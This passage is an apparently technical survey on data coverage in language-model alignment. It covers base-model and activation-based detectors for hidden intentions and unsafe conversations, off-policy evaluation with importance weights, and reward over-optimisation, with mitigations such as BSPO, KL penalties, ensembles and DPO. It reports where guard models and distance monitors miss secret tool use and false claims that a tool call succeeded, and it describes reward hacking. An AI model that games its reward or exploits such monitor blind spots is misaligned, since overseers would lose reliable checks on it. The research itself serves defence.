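The guide isn't given the prompt, so a manipulative prompt can't change its probabilities. For any prompt, the chance of a particular response is therefore guaranteed to be at most 2^(kn) × T × the guide's probability of it. But the guarantee covers only one exact response at a time, and there are too many off-topic responses to add up their bounds. It also doesn't cover bad advice on a permitted topic, such as advice to take a week's tablets on Sunday.

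*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses likelihood ratios from a base model to detect hidden intentions in a model's answers, such as a secret love of owls. It also tests whether the ratio only reflects the length of the answers. Removing the effect of length lowered the detector's accuracy on single answers from 0.88 to 0.81 (on the same scale as AUROC) in one comparison and changed it by at most 0.01 in the others.

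### Distances in internal activations

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They might reflect meaning better than token probabilities do, so researchers measure how far a new text's activations lie from those of familiar texts, often with the Mahalanobis distance.

Saghir shows how such scores can mislead. One score had an AUROC of 0.919 for telling spam from normal messages, but only 0.530 when the messages were of similar length. Another score summarises how activations change from layer to layer and measures the distance from normal examples. On hate speech it had an AUROC of 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information.

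The distance score fails because unfamiliar texts can form a tight cluster. For any group of texts,

average squared distance from the normal centre = squared distance between the centres + spread within the group

Suppose, in one dimension, that normal texts are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so their average squared distance from 0 is 1. If hateful texts are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average squared distance from 0 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so they look more normal than the normal texts do. Saghir tested only small models, and the same kind of score worked much better on spam and on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A distance score therefore needs testing on each kind of input it is meant to catch.

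Feng and colleagues tested whether activation distances and probabilities could help a *guard model*, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations. They trained it on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and secret use of tools. They also used *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text's tokens low probability on average. They set each monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

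| Monitor | Average share of failures caught | Extreme flattery | Secret tool use | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 58.6% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 53.8% | 8.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 59.9% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

Perplexity helped detect flattery, where many tokens were unusual. It did not help when only a few tokens in a long conversation were unusual, because averaging diluted them. In another set of models, the best combination based on a small model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger.

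The Swahili conversations were translations of safe ones, so flagging them was a false alarm about safety, although they were in fact unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the distance score, the share flagged fell to 7.6%. This makes false alarms easy to fix, but it also shows that a few examples can change what counts as familiar. The experiment doesn't show whether the detector would still catch an unsafe conversation in Swahili.

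### Positivity over features of a response

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) defines support by the features of a text instead of its wording. It studies preference data, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Ordinary positivity would require every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing, while *latent positivity* requires this only for every combination of the features that influence raters, such as truthfulness and conciseness. Latent positivity fails if, for example, complete answers are never short, because the data then can't separate the effects of completeness and length on raters' choices. The idea resembles the text summaries of Gui and Veitch. It works only if the features include everything that affects raters' choices.

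Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured what happens when two features seldom vary separately. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that come with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They created artificial preferences from a known rule:

reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. In some sets, the response that was better on one of two features was usually better on the other too. Each reward model was trained on only the texts and the preferences. One test used new pairs like those in training, and the other used only trade-offs, where each response was better on a different feature.

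| Correlation between features in training | Expected share of trade-offs in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The expected shares come from their formula for normally distributed features, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.)

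Accuracy on trade-offs fell by 6.7 percentage points, while accuracy on similar pairs fell by only 1.7, so the usual held-out test would have missed most of the problem. Trade-offs were harder even with no correlation, so poor overlap explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. Strict latent positivity held throughout, since even the most correlated training set contained some trade-offs. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this kind of thin overlap is realistic.

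Another experiment removed the overlap completely, using simulated raters who cared about either helpfulness or avoiding harm. When each group rated only its own type of prompt, three reward models predicted ratings for the other type with 53.5% to 54.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. When prompts were assigned at random, accuracy was 60.0% to 63.7%. A model trained to ignore the link between raters and prompts did best when 10% of the examples were mismatched but worst when none were, so better training helped when data were sparse but couldn't make up for missing data.

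These experiments show that violations do harm, but they don't provide a routine way to check for them. A developer who had feature scores could count how often each combination occurs, as the clinic counted patients by severity and drug. UltraFeedback comes with such scores, but most preference data don't, and the developer would have to decide which features matter. Leaving out a feature that matters would make overlap look better than it is, as leaving out severity did in the clinic.

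### Agents that use tools

An agent's situation also includes search results, error messages and other output from its tools, and its actions include commands as well as text. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) finds that standard anomaly detectors, applied to general-purpose numerical summaries of text, are inadequate for checking agents' plans because they miss context and structure. It trains a specialised network to detect plans that don't fit their task. *TrajAD* (2026) creates abnormal runs by altering steps in correct ones, and reports that general-purpose language models are poor at telling the altered runs from the correct ones.

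*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) is closer to the robot monitors, because it fits its detectors only to healthy runs. It is meant for users who can't see a model's activations and have only records of the agent's behaviour. The detectors need recalibrating for each deployment, so normal behaviour in one setting is a poor reference for another. Like the robot studies, all three aim to detect faulty runs rather than unfamiliar situations.

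Feng and colleagues' benchmark includes a clearer gap in support. Tool calls always succeed in the training data, but in some test conversations a call fails or the tool doesn't exist, and the assistant responds as if the call had worked. None of the nine monitors they compared on one 9-billion-parameter model caught more than 2.7% of these conversations.

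## Judging a new language model from an old model's outputs

Suppose a developer has paid people to rate thousands of responses from an old language model and wants to use those ratings to estimate how they would rate a new model's responses. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The task is the same as estimating the value of "B for everyone" from the clinic's log, with the old model as the behaviour policy and the new one as the target policy.

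Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, proposed importance-weighted estimates for this task. To keep the problem manageable, they gave each prompt a fixed list of possible responses, such as a model's most frequent ones. Their simulations used lists of seven. With free text, there are far more possible responses and the weights vary much more.

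### A test with five models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on free text. They took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and dropped 39 for which they couldn't get reliable probabilities. Five models answered the remaining 4,961:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose responses served as the log.
- A clone, which was the same model with the same instructions and a different random seed.
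- The same model with a modified prompt, which told it to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that most improved the user's life.
- A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
- An unhelpful model, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 scored every response, and its scores served as the ground truth. GPT-4.1 nano, a judge model that costs about one-sixteenth as much, scored the same responses. The methods being compared had access to all the judge's scores but, in most runs, only some of GPT-5's.

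The weighting methods used only the logged responses. Landesberg and Narayan fed each one to the old and new models to get the two probabilities in its importance weight. The alternative was to have the judge score the new model's own responses, without weights. To calibrate the judge, they used responses that both the judge and GPT-5 had scored, and fitted a curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's score and the response's length. Length matters because judge models often favour long responses regardless of quality.

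| Method | Responses | Pairs of models ordered correctly | Error in the estimated score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Logged | 38% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | Logged | 47% | 0.025 |
| Uncalibrated judge | Fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge | Fresh | 94% | 0.026 |

The weighted estimates ordered 47% of the pairs correctly, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful model, which was meant to mislead people. A method that always ranked that model last and guessed the other six pairs would average 70%, so the weighted estimates must often have ranked it above other models.

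Most of the improvement came from the fresh responses, since even the uncalibrated judge ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Calibration mattered more for the scores than for the ranking. The 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the best intervals from calibrated scores contained it about 95% of the time. Adding the weighted log to the fresh responses did not help, since 94.1% of pairs were ordered correctly with it and 94.4% without it.

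### How the weights came to look healthy

The raw weights ranged from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10², and their effective sample size (ESS) was below 1% of the log for the three models that differed from the old one. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights:

1. Fit a rising curve and a falling curve that predict a response's weight from its judge score.
2. Mix the two curves with a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that give the estimate the least variance.
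3. If the variance of the mixed weights is above 1, pull them towards 1 until it isn't.
4. Rescale the weights to average 1.

This raised ESS to between 82% and 95% for the same three models, but the increase is partly automatic. When weights average 1,

ESS / n = 1 / (1 + variance of the weights)

so limiting the variance to 1 guarantees an ESS of at least 50%. The paper also proposes a minimum ESS of 30%, which stabilised weights can't fail under the default settings. Rescaling disables the mean-weight check as well, because the mean is then 1 whatever the log lacks.

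An ESS of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so the estimate for the new model is close to the old model's average score. This probably explains how stabilised weights could have a small error and still rank models no better than chance. The error was calculated without the unhelpful model, and the others had similar true scores, so giving them all nearly the same estimate is fairly accurate but useless for ranking.

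The ESS of the raw weights had been a correct warning. ESS can also be informative outside language modelling. Across the 540 simulated settings in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), higher ESS went with smaller errors in weighted estimates (correlation −0.41). An analyst who stabilises weights should therefore report the ESS from before that step.

### Target-typicality coverage

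Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by a lack of coverage: the old model seldom wrote the kind of response that the new one usually writes. They measure this with *target-typicality coverage* (TTC), which uses a response's average *surprisal* per token under the new model:

surprisal = −log π(y|x) / number of tokens

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the surprisal of the new model's own responses.
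2. Find the value that 90% of them fall below.
3. Count the share of logged responses that also fall below it.

Suppose 90% of the new model's responses have a surprisal below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61. If 190 of 1,000 logged responses also have a surprisal below 0.5, TTC is 19%.

In the experiment, TTC was 79.6% for the clone, 49.4% for the modified prompt, 25.6% for the unhelpful model and 19.0% for the larger model. Only the clone meets the 70% minimum that Landesberg and Narayan propose for relying on logged responses, a threshold they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

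A high TTC doesn't guarantee good coverage. An old model might have answered every question with the same ten-token refusal, while the new model almost never refuses. The new model might give the refusal's first token a probability of 0.01, but each of the other nine a probability of 0.98 once the refusal has begun. The average surprisal per token is then 0.48, so every logged response counts as typical and TTC is 100%, even though the log contains no answers.

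### The lower bound on the standard error

The paper also proves a limit on how precise a weighted estimate can be:

standard error ≥ (σ / √n) × (α / √TTC) × √(1 + χ²)

- σ/√n is ordinary sampling noise. Here n is the number of logged responses and σ measures how much the score of a given response varies when it is scored again.
- α/√TTC is the penalty for poor coverage. α is the share of the new model's responses that count as typical, which is 0.9 by definition.
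- √(1 + χ²) is the penalty for a mismatch among the typical responses. It is large when the old model wrote some of them far too rarely, so that a few logged responses carry most of the weight.

In this table, the coverage penalty follows from the reported TTC, and the last column is the paper's figure for both penalties together.

| New model | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised | TTC | Coverage penalty | Both penalties |
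|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |

Coverage in the TTC sense therefore explains little of the loss of precision. Incomplete coverage at most doubles the standard error, while the mismatch among typical responses multiplies the error by roughly 12 to 47 for the three models that differ from the old one. Of these three, the modified prompt has the best coverage but the largest total loss of precision.

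If σ is 0.1, a standard statistical test on the 4,961 responses from the larger model's test could still detect a difference of about 0.01 between two models with the coverage penalty alone. With both penalties, the difference would have to be about 0.13 to be detectable.

The bound has two other limitations. If a grader always gives the same response the same score, σ is zero, so the bound is zero however poor the coverage is. The proof also assumes exact importance weights. Stabilising the weights can reduce the estimate's standard error well below the bound, but it does so by pulling the estimate towards the old model's score.

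### Coverage or unreliable probabilities?

The clone provides a direct check on the recorded probabilities. It is the same model as the old one, so every weight should be exactly 1 and the raw ESS should be 100%, but the raw ESS was 26%. TTC should have been about 90%, since the logged responses and the clone's own come from the same distribution, but it was 79.6%.

Small errors per token are enough to reduce the effective sample size (ESS) to 26% of the logged sample. If the errors in the logarithm of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ESS as a share of the logged sample is exp(−s²), so an ESS of 26% implies s ≈ 1.16. The typical weight is then wrong by a factor of about three. Independent errors of about 7% per token would produce an error of that size in a 300-token response.

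Landesberg and Narayan suspect rounding errors, differences in how text was split into tokens, and inconsistencies in the online service that computed the probabilities. Han and Hu note a similar mismatch between training and text-generation software. A single token can cause much of the discrepancy. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in one system and about 0.01 in the other, while the remaining tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. Such a token changes the weight of the whole response by a factor of about 40.

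*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why numerical differences affect improbable tokens the most. These differences shift a token's log-odds, and the same shift changes a low probability by a larger percentage than a high one. For example, a shift of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.99 by about 0.2%, but raises a probability of 0.05 by about 21%.

We can roughly estimate how much of the failure these errors caused. If they were as large for the other three models as for the clone, and unrelated to the real differences between models, they would have cut each model's ESS to 26% of its true value. Correcting for that raises ESS from 0.4–0.7% to only about 1.5–2.7%, so real differences between the models would account for most of the loss. But the errors were probably larger for those three models, because they assign low probability to more of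 the tokens in the old model's responses than the clone does. Landesberg and Narayan write that they can't cleanly separate the two causes.

Their simulation with exact probabilities shows that real differences between the old and new policies can make TTC collapse on their own. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For moderate and large differences, TTC fell from over 80% to under 1% as the sequences grew longer, and the error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error with fresh sequences stayed near 0.01. These sequences were much simpler than real text, since each token was independent of the others and only the first affected the score. The real models' TTC of 19% to 49% suggests that the simulation exaggerates the collapse.

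The experiment gives no evidence that TTC is a better warning than raw ESS, because both accept the clone and reject the other three. Repeating the experiment with software that gives the clone an ESS of 100% would show how much of the failure remains.

### Checking the judge on each new model

Using fresh responses removes the need for weights, but it relies on the judge. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate the judge on the old model's responses, and the calibration may not hold for a model with a different style. They therefore recommend getting trusted scores for about 50 to 200 of each new model's responses and computing

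mean error = average of (trusted score − calibrated judge score)

If a statistical test shows that the mean error differs from zero, the developer should recalibrate the judge or withhold that model's score. The clone, the modified prompt and the larger model all passed this test. The unhelpful model failed with a mean error of −0.31, meaning the judge rated its responses far too highly, but the error was too small to move it from the bottom of the ranking.

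An error of that size is easy to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 100 responses would reliably detect a mean error of about 0.06, but detecting one of 0.02 would take nearly 800 responses. A pass is also weak evidence that the judge is accurate on particular topics, because it could be too generous on medical questions and equally harsh on legal ones.

In a separate experiment with programming problems, where automatic tests showed whether the code worked, the check flagged two models. One was GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge and overrated its own code by 0.065. The other wrote deliberately faulty code, which the judge overrated by 0.28. The judge scored 31% of that code in a low range that contained only a tenth of the old model's code, so the calibration had little data there. Fresh responses thus move the support problem from the text to the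 judge's scores, where it is much easier to see because a histogram of one number can reveal the gap.

Developers who can't get new ratings may still be able to correct the judge with old ones. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine fresh responses from the new model with human ratings of the old model's responses:

value = average judge score on new responses + weighted average of (human rating − judge score) on old responses

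The weights are chosen to make the old responses match the new ones as closely as possible in an *embedding*, a numerical summary of meaning. In one test on Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4 as the new model, the average error in its estimated win rate was 0.049. The error was 0.086 for the same correction without weights, and 0.414 for importance weighting alone, with weights estimated by a classifier. The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses, and that the old model wrote something similar to everything the new one writes. It could therefore miss that the judge overrates an unhelpful model if the old log contained no misleading answers.

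### When fresh responses are not enough

Collecting fresh responses is better than reweighting old ones when fresh responses are cheap and someone can grade them reliably. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that scoring 5,000 responses from each of five models would cost $55 with GPT-5, or about $4 with the cheap judge and a small sample of GPT-5 scores. A clinic choosing a new assistant could have it answer old messages and ask a pharmacist to grade a sample, without sending any answers to patients. The clinic has no equally safe way to find out what drug B does in severe illness.

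Old responses can be enough to evaluate a new policy if it only chooses among them. *Best-of-N* selection, for example, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the policy's value by reweighting stored responses, but the estimate becomes less precise as N grows. The effective sample size (ESS) fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

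When the outcome is a person's reaction, such as whether a patient takes the tablets or a user comes back next month, a judge reading the new model's text can only guess at it. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) deals with this by evaluating only which tool a coaching chatbot used and which style it adopted. These choices recur often enough to compare, and at most 0.29% of the importance weights exceeded the cap of 50. However, the pilot had only 23 sessions, and the evaluation doesn't cover the chatbot's exact wording.

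Testing a new model as an agent requires rerunning the environment as well as generating new text, because each command changes what the agent sees next. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the environment and let a different model continue. After a swap 30% of the way through, only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps in the original log matched the new run. When the same model continued instead, 27% to 74% matched, so randomness caused part of the divergence. A method that predicted the result of a swap from the second model's own log missed all three runs that succeeded after a swap and predicted two successes that didn't happen. These are few cases because the small models tested rarely solved a task.

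A developer can rerun coding tasks in a copy of the original environment, although this takes more compute than generating a reply. No such copy exists for an agent that negotiates with customers or transfers money, so the developer has to build a simulation, which may leave out important details, or run a limited trial with real people.

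## Keeping fine-tuning within the data behind the reward model

During fine-tuning, a language model can write far more responses than people have time to rate. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited set of human preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to train the language model (the policy). RLHF can fail when the policy produces responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, because the scores are then extrapolations.

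The reward model gives each response y a score r(y), and training on preference pairs fits the scores to

P(a rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of winning.

Suppose the clinic trains a reward model on staff replies of 30 to 150 words, and raters usually preferred the longer reply. The reward model may give a 600-word reply an even higher score, although nobody has rated one that long and few patients would finish reading it. Fine-tuning then makes such replies more common because it favours whatever scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, points out that this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average. The maximum in the Bellman update causes the same problem in offline reinforcement learning.

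### How over-optimisation develops

Researchers call this problem *reward over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold standard" reward model as a simulated rater. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

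Two formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy:

best-of-N selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this gain using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Training the proxy on more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

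### Behaviour-Supported Policy Optimisation

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Behaviour-Supported Policy Optimisation (BSPO), a method meant to keep the policy where the reward model has data. BSPO treats the reward model's training set as the log. The behaviour policy β(a|s) is the probability that a response in that set would continue with token a after the text s.

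One network, ScoreLM, estimates both β and the reward. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's word-predicting layer with a scoring layer. ScoreLM keeps both layers and learns from a combined loss:

loss = preference loss + 0.01 × next-token loss

The second term fits β to the responses in the training set. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models, with almost no extra computation.

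BSPO then changes the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens, if β(a|s) > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q_min, otherwise

BSPO leaves unsupported actions available but gives them the value Q_min, the lowest that any response could have. The original support operator in offline reinforcement learning instead excludes these actions when taking the maximum.

Suppose a reply is half written and γ is 1. The policy has a 70% chance of choosing a supported token, which leads to a reply with a score of 2. It has a 30% chance of choosing an unsupported token, which leads to a reply that the reward model overrates at 8. With Q_min = −15, the values are:

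| | Ordinary training | BSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the supported token | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the unsupported token | 8 | −15 |
| Average over both | 3.8 | −3.1 |
| Supported token compared with the average | −1.8 | +5.1 |

Training raises the probability of a token whose value is above average. Ordinary training therefore moves probability to the unsupported token, while BSPO moves it to the supported one.

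Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, repeating such updates leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Their description of BSPO as penalising unsupported tokens without affecting supported ones is strictly true only after the policy has stopped choosing unsupported tokens. Until then, the average of −3.1 also lowers the value of the supported tokens earlier in the reply.

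Because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, the algorithm in the paper's appendix counts a token as supported if its estimated probability is above 0.0001. Thresholds down to 0.000001 also worked, but learning was slower at 0.001 and 0.0000001. The researchers suggest that the highest threshold rejected some supported tokens and the lowest accepted some unsupported ones. Results were similar for minimum values from −10 to −25.

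### Do unsupported tokens signal bad scores?

Dai and colleagues tested this on responses from ordinary training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They classed a response as unsupported if it contained even one unsupported token. They then paired each response with the starting model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold standard preferred the same one. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds:

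| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the proxy was much less reliable on unsupported responses. Unsupported tokens became much more common as over-optimisation set in, but they stayed rare under BSPO.

The two groups of responses probably differ in other ways too. A single unsupported token makes the whole response count as unsupported, so longer responses are more likely to be unsupported. PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length during training, and the unsupported share grew too. Comparing responses of similar length from the same stage of training would show how much the unsupported tokens themselves matter.

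### Results and limits

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold standard and proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The proxies learned from 30,000 labelled pairs, and the policy was Alpaca-7B, a 2023 language model. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than the scores of five other methods, most of which over-optimised.

In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the gold standard as the judge. These are the shares of comparisons that each method won against the starting model:

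| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

These models are small by current standards, and other models replaced human raters, whose preferences vary more. BSPO also assumes that the reward model is reliable within its data and that every prompt has some supported response, though Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have none. If no reply to the patient whose dog ate the heart tablets is supported, every reply should get the minimum value, and training can't favour a good one. In practice, ScoreLM would probably still give common words a high probability, so BSPO might not detect the gap.

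### Distance from what?

Other methods also try to keep the policy where scores are reliable, but they measure distance differently:

| Method | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| BSPO | Probability of each token in the reward model's data | Bad advice can consist of ordinary words |
| KL penalty | Distance from the starting model | The reward model's data may come from elsewhere |
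| Ensemble | Disagreement between reward models | The models can share a mistake |
| Pessimistic reward model | How far a score can fall without contradicting the data | Good responses with little data can score too low |

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from the reward, where π₀ is the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the BSPO experiments, policies with a KL penalty over-optimised at distances where BSPO was still improving. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the region near the starting model and the region covered by the reward model's data.

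The amount of preference data also limits how far it is useful to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt, and σ the spread in quality between responses. With p = 0.001, increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 4.1 to 6.4. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter, and a KL limit above 6.4 doesn't raise it further. In experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The proof treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, and a single KL limit doesn't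 show which responses the data cover.

Ensembles score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree. Averaging four models' scores halves the typical independent error but leaves shared errors unchanged. Four reward models trained on the clinic's short replies could all overrate the 600-word reply, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the score is reliable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the members had different pretraining runs, but did not eliminate it because some error patterns appeared in every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

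Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their method, PET, takes the response that best-of-N selection would pick and adjusts the reward model to reduce

(score of that response − score of a reference response) + weight × error in predicting raters' choices

The second term keeps scores high where the preference data justify them, so scores fall mainly where data are sparse. On a standard summarisation task, the share of best-of-N summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Policies trained on the adjusted rewards without a KL penalty also performed well, despite having a large KL divergence from the data.

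Too much pessimism can limit how much a policy improves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that standard robust optimisation, which trains the policy against the worst plausible reward, reached a lower peak gold score than plain PPO.

### Pessimism in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection can over-optimise without any training, since a larger N gives more chances of finding a response that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual responses:

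adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The prediction error works like the unfamiliarity score that Römer and colleagues used for robots, except that the small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features instead of a random network's outputs. The small network trains on responses from the language model, which stand in for the reward model's training data.

Yu and colleagues trained this network only on school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K, then tested it on two other collections as well. These are the shares of correct answers when selecting from 512 responses:

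| Problems | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, selection by reward alone peaked at 17.3% and then fell to 1.7% as the number of responses grew. The penalty worked better there on its own than combined with the reward model's scores. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, it moved a long, incorrect answer that lacked the required format from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

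Making the network more accurate did not improve the results. One version had about half the prediction error of another but selected slightly fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues explain that if a network also predicts the features of unusual responses well, it can't be used to distinguish them from typical ones.

### Coverage without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it increases

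log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

This difference doesn't depend on how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write reply 1 or reply 2 and never writes reply 3. One policy gives replies 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Reply 1 is 1.5 times as likely as reply 2 under both policies, so both have the same DPO loss, even though the second policy writes reply 3, which isn't in the data, half the time.

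Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs *global coverage* to guarantee a good policy. This means that a constant C must exist such that

π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy and every response. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the reward on the data. Ordinary RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL distance of the starting model, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. It samples new responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, so it would penalise reply 3.

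However, the limit for RLHF can be very large, because a small KL divergence allows a huge increase in the probability of a rare response, as it does in offline reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with a KL penalty on newly sampled responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate against the comparison summaries rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49.

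Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent reward hacking. They construct examples with three options, in which more than half the data cover the best option but a bad option has very little data. DPO and several related methods then end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least

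1/(e × (1 + e)) ≈ 10%

One factor is the probability that an option expected to appear once in a large data set appears exactly once, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The other is the probability that a rater prefers that option even though it is worse than its rival by 1 point, which is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. When both happen, the method learns from a single misleading choice.

No policy in these examples can make one option more than e times as likely as another, so if the starting model treats the options equally, the KL divergence never exceeds about 0.12. The failure requires preference data that don't come from the starting model, as is common when developers reuse public data sets. Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that a good option with little data can look bad by chance, so training can damage a starting model that was already the best available. Their method relies more on well-covered options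 and gradually reduces the influence of untrustworthy labels. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

### Is missing support the cause?

Reward models also make mistakes on inputs that their training data covers. The proxies in the BSPO experiments disagreed with the gold standard on 24% to 28% of supported pairs. Random errors of this kind make the real gain in quality smaller than the gain in score. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is real. Gao and colleagues point out that true quality would then still rise with the score, so this kind of noise alone can't explain why true quality eventually declines.

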